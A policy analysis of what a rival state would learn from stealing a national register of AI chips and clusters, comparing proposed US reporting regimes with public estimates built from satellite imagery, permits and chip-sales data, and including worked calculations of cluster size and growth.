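# The intelligence value to an adversary of a national register of AI chips and clusters

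## What a national register of AI chips would contain

A national register of AI chips is a central government record of the processors that companies use to build and run advanced AI. It lists who holds the chips, where, how many, and sometimes for what purpose. Proposals to govern AI through computing power often depend on such a register, because a government would struggle to enforce limits on chips without counting them. The record would also interest a rival state, so officials who design a register or assess a breach of one need to estimate what a thief would gain. That estimate starts with a list of the register's fields.

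An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Companies network thousands of these chips into a cluster so that the chips can work on one job. The most important job for policy is the training run, the continuous computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. A frontier run is among the largest of its time. Because chip models differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

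Governments focus on hardware because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and so hard to track. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, and that large-scale training often takes thousands of them in a data center that uses a great deal of power. The paper calls this property detectability and counts it among the reasons why governing AI through computing power is feasible. Detectability also helps a rival, because a site that is easy for a regulator to find is easy for a foreign intelligence service to find.

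A register's fields depend largely on its purpose. A safety regulator wants to know who can train a frontier model, and when. An export-control agency wants to know whether a chip sold to a buyer in one country has ended up in another. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) said of the most advanced chips that "we have no idea where they go". Defense planners want an inventory of industrial capacity. An environmental agency wants data on electricity and water use and does not need to count chips.

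### The Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024

The fullest official design for a national register came from the US Commerce Department. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the department to collect reports from companies developing the most capable AI models and from anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large computing cluster. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, drafted a regulation to implement this requirement and published it in the Federal Register in September 2024.

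The duty to report would apply to any training run of more than 10^26 computational operations, and to any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training whose machines are linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. The link could be indirect, so if machine A connects to B at that speed and B connects to C, all three would belong to the same cluster. The networking condition separates a cluster that can work on a single job from a hall full of computers doing unrelated work.

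An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the cluster threshold equals roughly 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical peak would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. At 40 percent of peak, a more realistic rate for a large run, it would need about four weeks. Smaller sites, including many that do useful AI work, would not have entered the register through the cluster threshold.

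BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. A rival would have learned almost nothing from a leak of the holders' names, since anyone who follows the industry could already name most of them. BIS expected the number to grow as the technology advanced, but it also planned to update the thresholds, which might have limited the growth.

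Each quarter, a company would have notified BIS of any run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. Because each quarterly notice covered six months of plans, a run planned well in advance would normally appear in two notices before it began.

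Most of the sensitive detail would have been in the answers. The draft obliged BIS to ask about these topics:

- training activities, under way or planned, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them
- the ownership and possession of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and the measures protecting those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model
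- other information bearing on the models' safety and reliability, or on national security

Location is missing from that list. The executive order required holders to report the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power. BIS repeated this in the preamble to the draft, but the operative text left those fields to the questionnaire. An assessor could not tell from the rule alone whether the register recorded a cluster's location by building or only by county, which makes a large difference to a rival choosing targets. The assessor would have to look at the forms.

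The reports also served a wider purpose than AI safety. In BIS's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, then the head of the bureau, described them as part of its long history of surveying the defense industrial base. Their legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president gather information about industry for national defense. Section 705 of the act forbids publishing or disclosing what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

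That clause restrains officials but does not prevent theft. BIS seems to have been aware of the gap. In the Federal Register notice, it described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it.

The rule never took effect. On January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final version, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the proposal was based. But BIS had already sent a mandatory survey, on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the kind of model the order covered, so the department has held a one-time version of these records. Answers from early 2024 would be a poor guide to the clusters of late 2026. A stolen record therefore has a shelf life, meaning the time it stays accurate enough to act on.

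### Registers built for other purposes

A government could track individual chips instead of clusters. Sastry and colleagues listed an international AI chip registry among the ways to make AI development more visible, and a single country could keep a similar one. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and its maker, sellers and successive owners would report every transfer. Anyone with the register could add up a company's holdings without relying on the company's own declaration, and the register would include holdings far below the 2024 thresholds.

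A thief who stole this register would get a much longer file with much less in each entry. It might show who owned a given batch of 100,000 chips, but not what the chips were computing or what they were scheduled to run next. Sastry and colleagues still named the leakage of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing AI through computing power.

The design closest to becoming law covers exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the original text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. It would oblige the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chips before they are exported. Export license holders would have to report credible information that a chip had left its approved location, reached a different user or been tampered with. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a register of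 the location and current end-user of every covered chip.

Location verification gives only a chip's approximate location. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), favors a ping-based method, with physical inspections to follow up leads. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, and using several servers can narrow the area. This is precise enough to raise suspicion that a chip has left its approved country, but of little use for telling one building from the next.

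The more exact information would be in a separate list of where each chip is supposed to be, which somebody has to keep in order to notice that a chip is out of place. CSET recommends that a single body, whether BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, keep this list and remain responsible for it even when a chip changes hands several times. The list would in effect be a register, whatever it was called, and a contractor or company might hold it outside the government's networks.

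The list would include almost no American sites, though, because the bill concerns chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a revised text for the House version of the annual defense bill. That text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), states that nothing in the section directs the department to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. A rival that stole the record would learn about American chips in places such as the Gulf or Southeast Asia, but little about clusters in the United States.

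Huizenga's text also accepts on-site audits and periodic attestations in place of pings, so the quality of the entries could vary considerably between holders. It leaves out Cotton's proposal that the department study workload verification, meaning checks on what a chip is computing. If the register included the results of such checks, it would contain some information about how chips are used as well as where they are.

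A state that buys smuggled chips might also want the export record because it would show which diversions the department had noticed. That would help the rival and hurt export enforcement, but it has little to do with sabotage or with tracking the pace of American AI. Opponents of the bill also worry about the location function itself, which would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that the chips power, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. An assessor should consider the harm from a weakness in the chip separately from the harm from a stolen list.

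As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is still a bill, but Congress may decide its fate soon. By late August it was one of three chip bills in the Senate's version of the defense bill (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for including the chip measures in the final package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's approval was the last the bills needed to join the package, and the text could appear within days.

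According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on November 30 that customers outside the United States who rent out AI chips as a cloud service must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Some of the information a register would hold may therefore be in a private company's files first.

Environmental reporting could cover the same buildings. In June 2026 Representative Don Beyer, with Nanette Barragán, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version a day later. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill would require operators to report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency on any AI facility, or connected group of facilities, with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts.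 A 2024 predecessor had left reporting voluntary.

These reports would describe chips only indirectly. A facility's load includes cooling and other overheads, so it exceeds the power that the computing equipment can draw. The operator files the report, but a tenant often uses the data center, and this separate company may be the AI developer that a rival cares about. The agency would publish everything in the reports except confidential commercial information, so a thief would gain only that information.

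### What exists and what remains a proposal

None of these four designs is in force in the United States. The government's information is scattered across answers to the 2024 survey and export license applications, which already specify where a chip will go and who will use it. The European Union has gone further on environmental reporting. Since 2024, it has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use to a European database, but that database does not count AI chips either.

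| Field | 2024 proposed rule | Chip-by-chip register | Chip Security Act record | 50 MW reporting bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Never took effect | Idea in policy research | Bill, close to joining the defense bill | Bill, introduced June 2026 |
| Holder | Yes | Yes, through every sale | Current end-user | Operator, often not the tenant |
| Place | Yes, under the executive order; precision left to the forms | Depends on the version | Yes, for chips abroad | By facility |
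| Quantity | Total computing power per cluster | Every chip | Every covered chip abroad | No chip count |
| Use | Training activities | No | No | No |
| Plans | Six months ahead | No | No | No |
| Protective measures | Yes | No | No | No |
| Updates | Quarterly | At each transfer | No fixed interval | Yearly |
| Open to the public | No | Depends on the version | No provision for it | Yes, except confidential commercial information |

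Only a register on the 2024 model, shown in the table's first column, would contain companies' plans and protective measures, which they have the strongest reasons to keep private. A breach of that register would therefore expose information that a breach of the other three would not, even if all four listed the same data centers.

### Sorting losses from things the rival already knew

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register of frontier AI models and considers how much hardware information each entry should include. It warns that recording the hardware's location could expose the sites to physical attack, sabotage or espionage, and that details of the types and amounts of hardware could make cyberattacks on particular data centers easier. A breach might also intensify the race between developers.

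They cited nuclear power plants as a precedent for governments keeping dangerous information safe. As a counterexample, they cited the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which a hacking group based in China accessed 22.1 million records. They advised against requiring detailed hardware information. Instead, they recommended that developers report the total computing capacity of their clusters and, less strongly, the number and models of their AI chips.

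This compromise protects better against a rival planning an attack than against one judging how far ahead or behind it is. It leaves out the locations, which would help the first, but includes total capacity, which the second would want most. McKernon and colleagues keep total capacity in because it is a useful proxy for what a developer's models can do, which also makes it useful to a foreign ministry.

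As a list of possible harms, the warning is sound. The size of each harm depends on something outside the register, namely what the rival knows already. It has its own spies, and it has open sources: material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, permits, company statements and news, from which independent researchers already track many large sites. So the question to put to every field is what the rival would know or do differently with the records. The improvement in its decisions, beyond what its other sources already allow, is the records' added value. (Decision theory has a formula for this, the value of information, but the question in words is enough for sorting fields.)

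Information from the register may not change what a rival does. Suppose that a stolen entry gives a company's name, the county where its cluster stands, the cluster's capacity and a frontier run planned for August. The rival's analysts already knew the company and the county from the local press, so those two fields add nothing. They had estimated the capacity to within a fifth, so the official figure removes some doubt, but that helps only if it could change a decision, such as how many chips the rival should buy next year. The August date is new to them, but its value depends on whether the rival could do anything in August that it would not have done anyway, and on whether the company keeps to its schedule.

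To assess a breach, the assessor has to go through the register column by column and write down what the rival would have put in each one the day before the theft. The loss is what the register adds to that. Assessors commonly count everything in the file as a loss instead, because every page is marked "confidential" and the rival's prior knowledge takes work to reconstruct. They then report 15 famous company names as 15 compromised secrets, and the next budget is spent guarding columns that a rival could have filled in from a newspaper. It is also a mistake to dismiss the whole theft because most of the entries were public, since a single column on protective measures might contain facts that had never appeared anywhere else.

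## Finding the largest clusters and measuring their size

A rival looking for another country's largest clusters can start with a free public database. *AI data centers* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, gives the location, owner, power and estimated computing capacity of 96 large sites, and can be downloaded as a spreadsheet. Epoch AI puts the sites' combined IT power (the electricity their computing equipment can draw) at 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, compared with a peak demand of 11 gigawatts for New York City.

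The institute works from commercial satellite images and public documents. A rival can use the same sources, so an assessor should assume that the rival knew at least the institute's figures before a theft.

### From satellite images to a chip count

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI learns of most data centers from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then looks for the buildings in satellite images. It first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times story. Sometimes it finds one site while looking for another. While trying to locate part of a Meta project in Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same business park.

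Once they have found a site, they look for permits and company statements. American local governments often put permits online. An air-quality permit for backup generators lists the number of generators and how much power each supplies. Their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly well below. The application may also name the owner and give the number of planned buildings. Some companies publish the figures themselves. Crusoe, which developed the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report.

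For most sites nobody has published a chip count, so the researchers work it out from the cooling equipment. Practically all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and the machinery that removes the heat from a large AI data center usually stands outdoors or on the roof. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from features that an analyst can measure in an image, such as the number and diameter of its fans. The first formula is then:

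IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is there because the equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies, which are not part of IT power. A second formula converts power into chips:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maker's rating for the chip alone. The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the same server, and the IT overhead accounts for the rest of the computing equipment in the building. The two overheads together come to about 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 servers, so for every watt an AI chip uses, other computing equipment uses another 0.74 watts.

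The formula works only if the analyst knows which chip is inside, which they usually have to infer. Epoch AI keeps separate estimates of which companies bought which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. A Google data center that opened in early 2026 would therefore contain a mix of two recent generations of Google's TPUs. The analyst then multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed and divides by the speed of an H100 to get the site's capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds for this calculation. The cluster threshold in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal uses 16-bit precision, at which an H100 is about half as fast.

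### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts (MW), the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. The error could be somewhat larger for unfamiliar designs, because Epoch tuned its model on some of the same reference data it used to measure the errors. Based on product specifications alone, an estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch has not seen an error that large.

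The most striking match is at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. This is good evidence for the cooling model, but it tests only the first part of the calculation, since even a perfect estimate of how much heat a building can shed would not identify the chips producing it.

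Abilene is a broader test because it draws on several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI collected six estimates of the site's power, some from direct reports and others from cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, including overheads, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. A large error is unlikely when such different sources agree to within about 40 percent, because their mistakes are mostly unrelated. An out-of-date permit, for example, has little to do with a wrong fan size in a cooling model.

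At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, applied the wrong model and got 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that was unrealistic for a building of that size. An overestimate of 50 percent might have gone into the database unnoticed, at least until a permit or a company statement contradicted it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a second study of the method. It responds to Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, a coauthor of the paper by Sastry and colleagues on governing computing power, who argued in late 2024 that analysts would find it difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or their power use from satellite images. The study acknowledges that chips are not visible from orbit, but argues that images are useful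 for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity.

Its first case is a 100 MW data center that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. According to the study, the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Even so, anyone who relied on the press release would have thought construction was months further along than it was.

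The second case is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, where Epoch AI's method gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW. The published figure of 300 MW falls within that range, but the top is two and a half times the bottom. The test is also not independent, because the numbers come from Epoch AI's own model and the study's author had contributed to the database. The Ajman comparison is more independent, but it concerns construction progress rather than the amount of computing inside.

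The Federation of American Scientists also reports that xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. A register that relied on companies' own reports could contain similar errors. A stolen figure would still deserve more trust than an estimate from fan sizes, but a careful rival would compare it with the images.

### What a stolen entry would replace

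Suppose a rival's analysts estimate that a building has 100 MW of IT power and believe it contains chips rated at 1.2 kilowatts, about the rating of Nvidia's B200 in its densest servers. With the combined overhead of 1.74, each chip accounts for 1.2 × 1.74 = 2.088 kilowatts, so the building would hold about 48,000 chips (100,000 kilowatts / 2.088). If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the count could be from about 34,000 to 67,000. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the B200 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the building would have the capacity of about 120,000 H100s, with a range of 86,000 to 168,000.

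That range covers only errors in the power estimate. If the building contains older H100s, rated at 700 watts, the same 100 MW would support about 82,000 chips. The analysts' chip count would then be far too low and their capacity estimate far too high. Both true figures would lie outside their ranges even though their power estimate was exactly right.

A register entry would remove most of this work. Say that the true number is 52,000 B200s:

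| | Analysts' estimate | Entry in a chip-by-chip register | Entry on the 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW (71 to 140) | Not listed | Not listed |
| Chip type | B200, by assumption | B200 | Only if the form asks |
| Number of chips | 48,000 (34,000 to 67,000) | 52,000 | Only if the form asks |
| H100-equivalents | 120,000 (86,000 to 168,000) | 130,000, from the public data sheet | 130,000 |

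In this example the rival's estimate was only 8 percent too low, but the rival could not have known that before the theft. The theft lets it rule out 34,000 and 67,000, though this would rarely change a decision about a single building.

When an analyst adds up dozens of sites across a country, overestimates at some will partly cancel underestimates at others. A wrong assumption about chip type doesn't cancel, because an analyst who misjudges what a company has been buying will repeat the mistake at every site the company owns. Knowing exact chip types would therefore improve a rival's estimate of the national total more than knowing exact chip counts at a few famous sites.

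The two largest American sites by power show how much computing capacity depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Yet Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s and New Carlisle only about 820,000, because Amazon mostly deploys its own Trainium chips, which deliver less computing per watt. A rival that ranked the sites by their cooling equipment would therefore put them in the wrong order. It could avoid this mistake without a stolen register, because the chips' owners have been open about which family of chips they use.

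### Sites and tenants missing from the public data

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because both the capacity of the listed sites and the total capacity of all AI chips sold are estimates.

A good deal of the other half is probably in older or smaller buildings rather than in very large undiscovered sites, because the institute looks mainly at sites that opened in 2024 or later and examines the largest first. Coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database that November with 13 American sites and about 15 percent of global capacity. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reported more than 60 sites and roughly 27 percent by July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI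 data centers* gives 86 sites and 44 percent for September. Some of the additions were new buildings, but many were sites that anyone could have found earlier by doing the work. A state with a few dozen full-time analysts could presumably have done so.

Some gaps will be harder to close. Data centers below 100 MW get less news coverage and look more like other commercial buildings, and many of them together could hold a significant amount of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists adds that images are poorly suited to finding even very large sites from scratch, because a big plain building could be many things. The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard data center, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Where the authorities publish no permits, outsiders can see what a company has built but know much less about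 what it plans to build next.

A register would fill some of these gaps, depending on which sites it covers. By the formula above, the 2024 proposal's threshold of roughly 100,000 H100s corresponds to about 122 MW of IT power, or about 84 MW for a B200 cluster with the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's coverage becomes sparse below about the same size. An adversary who stole a register based on the 2024 proposal would therefore learn of few small sites. A chip-by-chip register would include even a cluster of 5,000 chips in a rented hall that no journalist had written about, but such a cluster is poorly suited to a frontier training run.

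The identities of a data center's tenants are a more valuable secret. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any given data center is often secret. Developers' total computing power is less secret, because Epoch AI publishes estimates of it for five leading developers. A rival usually doesn't know which developer is in which building, or what share of the chips it uses there. The rival would need this information to connect a site with a particular AI project. Not every register contains this information. Companies asked to name the "holder" of a cluster may give the landlord's name, so the assessor has to check what they wrote.

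An outsider who sees eight buildings with 800 MW between them cannot tell from the roofs whether the owner can use all of it for one job. This gap is less obvious, but it matters more for the largest training runs. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within about 10 kilometers, and have the same hardware owner or operator, whether or not they share a network. The 2024 proposal defined a cluster by the speed of the links between machines, so a register that used its definition would show which buildings could work on the same job. A rival that wanted to know the largest run its competitor could attempt at a single site would have good reason to look at it.

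Finally, a complete list would show the rival whether its analysts had missed any large clusters. Suppose they already knew of all 15 of the largest clusters in the register. Without the list, the rival's planners would still have to allow for a sixteenth, and might spend money on searching for it or on preparing for a surprise. With the stolen list, they could rule it out. They could rely on the list less if companies had failed to report clusters or if the law exempted the government's own computers, because large clusters could then be missing from it.

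### Why it matters whose register is stolen

All of this assumes that the public already knows a good deal, which is truer of the United States than of China. Only three of the 60 or so largest sites in Liang's July count were Chinese. Two sites show the difference in openness. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes an American data center that is still under construction, but it names Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and projects a capacity of about 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes one of the largest sites in China, which is already running, and estimates its capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents. It also estimates that the chips are Huawei Ascend 910Cs, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses them.

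Cottier and Bye's November 2026 study of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia illustrates how much outsiders can learn about a site in a closed country. They bought high-resolution images of three zones that contain nearly identical three-story buildings, and ruled out one zone because it has far too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. In the other two, they found four buildings that looked finished, with room for 286 MW of IT power. Colored smears on some of the fans in the images showed that the fans were turning, which was one reason to think that three of the buildings were already operating.

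*Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's database page for the site, also uses evidence other than satellite imagery. It draws on a local government announcement that one building had passed its completion filing in September 2026. It also multiplies each building's capacity by the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent, which brings the running total to 170 MW. Without the occupancy figure, the estimate of the site's computing power would have been almost a third higher.

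The outsiders had the least evidence about the chips. Neither the images nor Huawei's disclosures gave a count, so Cottier and Bye inferred one from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that four months pass between a sale and deployment. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If power were the only uncertainty and the errors were roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the usual factor of 1.4 would give an interval of about 53,000 to 125,000. The extra width presumably comes from not knowing which chips Huawei installed, how many there are and how well they perform.

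This is already precise enough for some decisions. Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or 13 percent at the top of the interval, so an American official can tell without stolen data that it does not rival the largest American clusters. The same official could not say with confidence whether Horinger is larger than the site at Ulanqab, and would have even more trouble estimating the Chinese total.

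Official Chinese figures tend to be too coarse to help. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, relayed a state media figure of 277 exaflops (277 × 10^18 operations per second) of AI computing for all of Inner Mongolia. That would equal about 140,000 H100s if the officials counted 8-bit operations, and about 280,000 if they counted 16-bit ones. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, expresses the hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate of its own.

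News reports can help identify large clusters, but they leave out facts that a register would list first. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, not train them. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Tom's Hardware covered a one-gigawatt data center that another developer, Z.ai, had built around Chinese chips, but the story's source did not disclose its location. The site's power capacity is also a poor guide to how many chips it holds. At Horinger's ratio of power to chips, filling a gigawatt would take well over half of the roughly 812,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in a year, and Tom's Hardware notes that China can build the building much faster than it can make the chips.

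A Chinese register would therefore be worth much more to Washington than an American one would be to Beijing, at least for locating and sizing the largest clusters. The Chinese register would replace a fourfold range of estimates for Horinger with a count, identify the user at Ulanqab, and give the location of Z.ai's site. More importantly, it would give a national total, and the debate over export controls partly depends on that total. An American register would give Beijing better numbers for sites that its analysts can already name and roughly measure.

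The contrast has limits, since China also publicizes some of its sites. Three years before the satellite study, the state newspaper Global Times gave the location of the Horinger cluster and said it could hold about 950,000 servers, in *A glimpse of Horinger data center cluster in N China* (2023). An American record of exported chips, such as the one under the proposed Chip Security Act, would also cover sites outside America. The Federation of American Scientists counts Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, like China, among the less transparent countries, so Beijing could learn more from an entry about a site there than from one about a famous site in Texas. The assessor still has to check each foreign site individually, since Epoch AI already lists one in Malaysia among the five largest data centers in the world by IT power.

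### Comparing a stolen file with the public record

Assessors are especially likely to overcount what an adversary has learned when the stolen file contains well-known addresses. Suppose its entry for Abilene gives the location, the capacity, and Oracle as the holder. A spreadsheet that anyone can download already lists the location and the owner, along with a capacity estimate that is unlikely to be far off. The entry adds only the official capacity and whatever the company wrote about tenants or the network.

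An assessor who knows Epoch AI's database well may make the opposite mistake and forget how much it leaves out. If the stolen file lists 140 sites and 60 of them are in the database, the assessor still has to check the other 80. Some will turn up in a local newspaper or a permit office, and the assessor should count those as known. The rest may be real losses, especially if they include a large site whose size outsiders could not estimate.

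The version of the database the assessor uses also matters. Epoch AI's database grew from about 60 sites in July 2026 to 86 in September, so an assessor who checks a register stolen in July against the September version will count too many sites as already public. The thief would have known about the sites added in between roughly two months before anyone who relied on public data.

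## Measuring how fast computing capacity is growing

A rival can learn where it stands today from a list of clusters, but to plan it also needs the rate of growth, because its competitor will keep building. If the size of the largest site grows 3.3-fold in a year, a state that takes a year to match today's largest site will then have one less than a third the size of the new largest. The rate also determines how long the rival has to respond. Its planners might think a competitor would become dangerous with a cluster five times as large as today's largest. They would have about 16 months if the record size doubles every seven months, or about 28 if it doubles every twelve, and 28 months may be long enough to build something in response.

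### Public evidence of growth

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The trend rests on only ten observations, so Epoch AI refitted it 1,000 times, randomly shifting the sizes and dates each time. Most of the fits gave growth of between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling time of five to ten months.

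The trend has held since then. If it is extended to early December, the largest cluster would have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's newest update, which covers 99 sites, puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million, up from 1.1 million in the 96-site version.

The record for power capacity has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI. The difference implies that computing per watt at the largest sites grows roughly 1.4-fold each year. A rival that watched only the cooling equipment would therefore underestimate the growth in computing, even if it measured the power perfectly.

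Chip sales are the best evidence for the worldwide total. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how to turn company accounts into chip counts. For AMD, it estimates how much data-center revenue comes from AI chips and divides that amount by an average price. The calculation relies on AMD's statement that these chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, but its supplier Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue every quarter, and Broadcom's managers have told investors that 65 to 70 percent of it comes from custom AI processors. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 percent interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

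The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. When sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock soon grows at about the same rate.

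| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest site | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Computing capacity sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | 7 to 8 months |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's analysis of the developers' spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

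Listed companies also tell investors about their plans. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, would spend $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026 and expected a significant increase in 2027. By the summer Alphabet had added another $15 billion, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were on track to spend a combined $700 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. These sums also buy land and buildings, and chip prices change, so dollars are only a rough guide to computing capacity. But the spending plans extend further ahead than the six months of plans in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. So does OpenAI's internal forecast, reported by Epoch AI, that its data-center capacity will reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025.

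Construction also gives advance notice of new capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a major American data center takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. The first phase at Abilene took only 13. The chips usually arrive at the end of construction. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing. An outsider can therefore see much of next year's capacity while it is being built, but has to guess which chips will go in.

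### How much a theft would improve the growth estimate

Suppose a site's capacity doubles every seven months. In six months it grows by a factor of

2^(6/7) = 1.811

A rival's analysts estimate the capacity at the start and at the end, and each estimate is probably within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, the accuracy that Epoch AI gives for its power estimates. If the two errors are independent, they will rarely reach their limits in opposite directions at once. The combined error factor is therefore 1.4^√2 = 1.609, and not the full 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. The analysts' growth figure would probably fall between

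1.811 / 1.609 = 1.13 and 1.811 × 1.609 = 2.9

The doubling time in months is six times ln 2, divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor over six months. The low end of the growth range gives a doubling time of about 35 months, and the high end gives about 4. With only that range, the analysts could not tell whether a site was growing slowly or very fast. From two stolen filings with the true capacities, they could calculate the actual doubling time of seven months.

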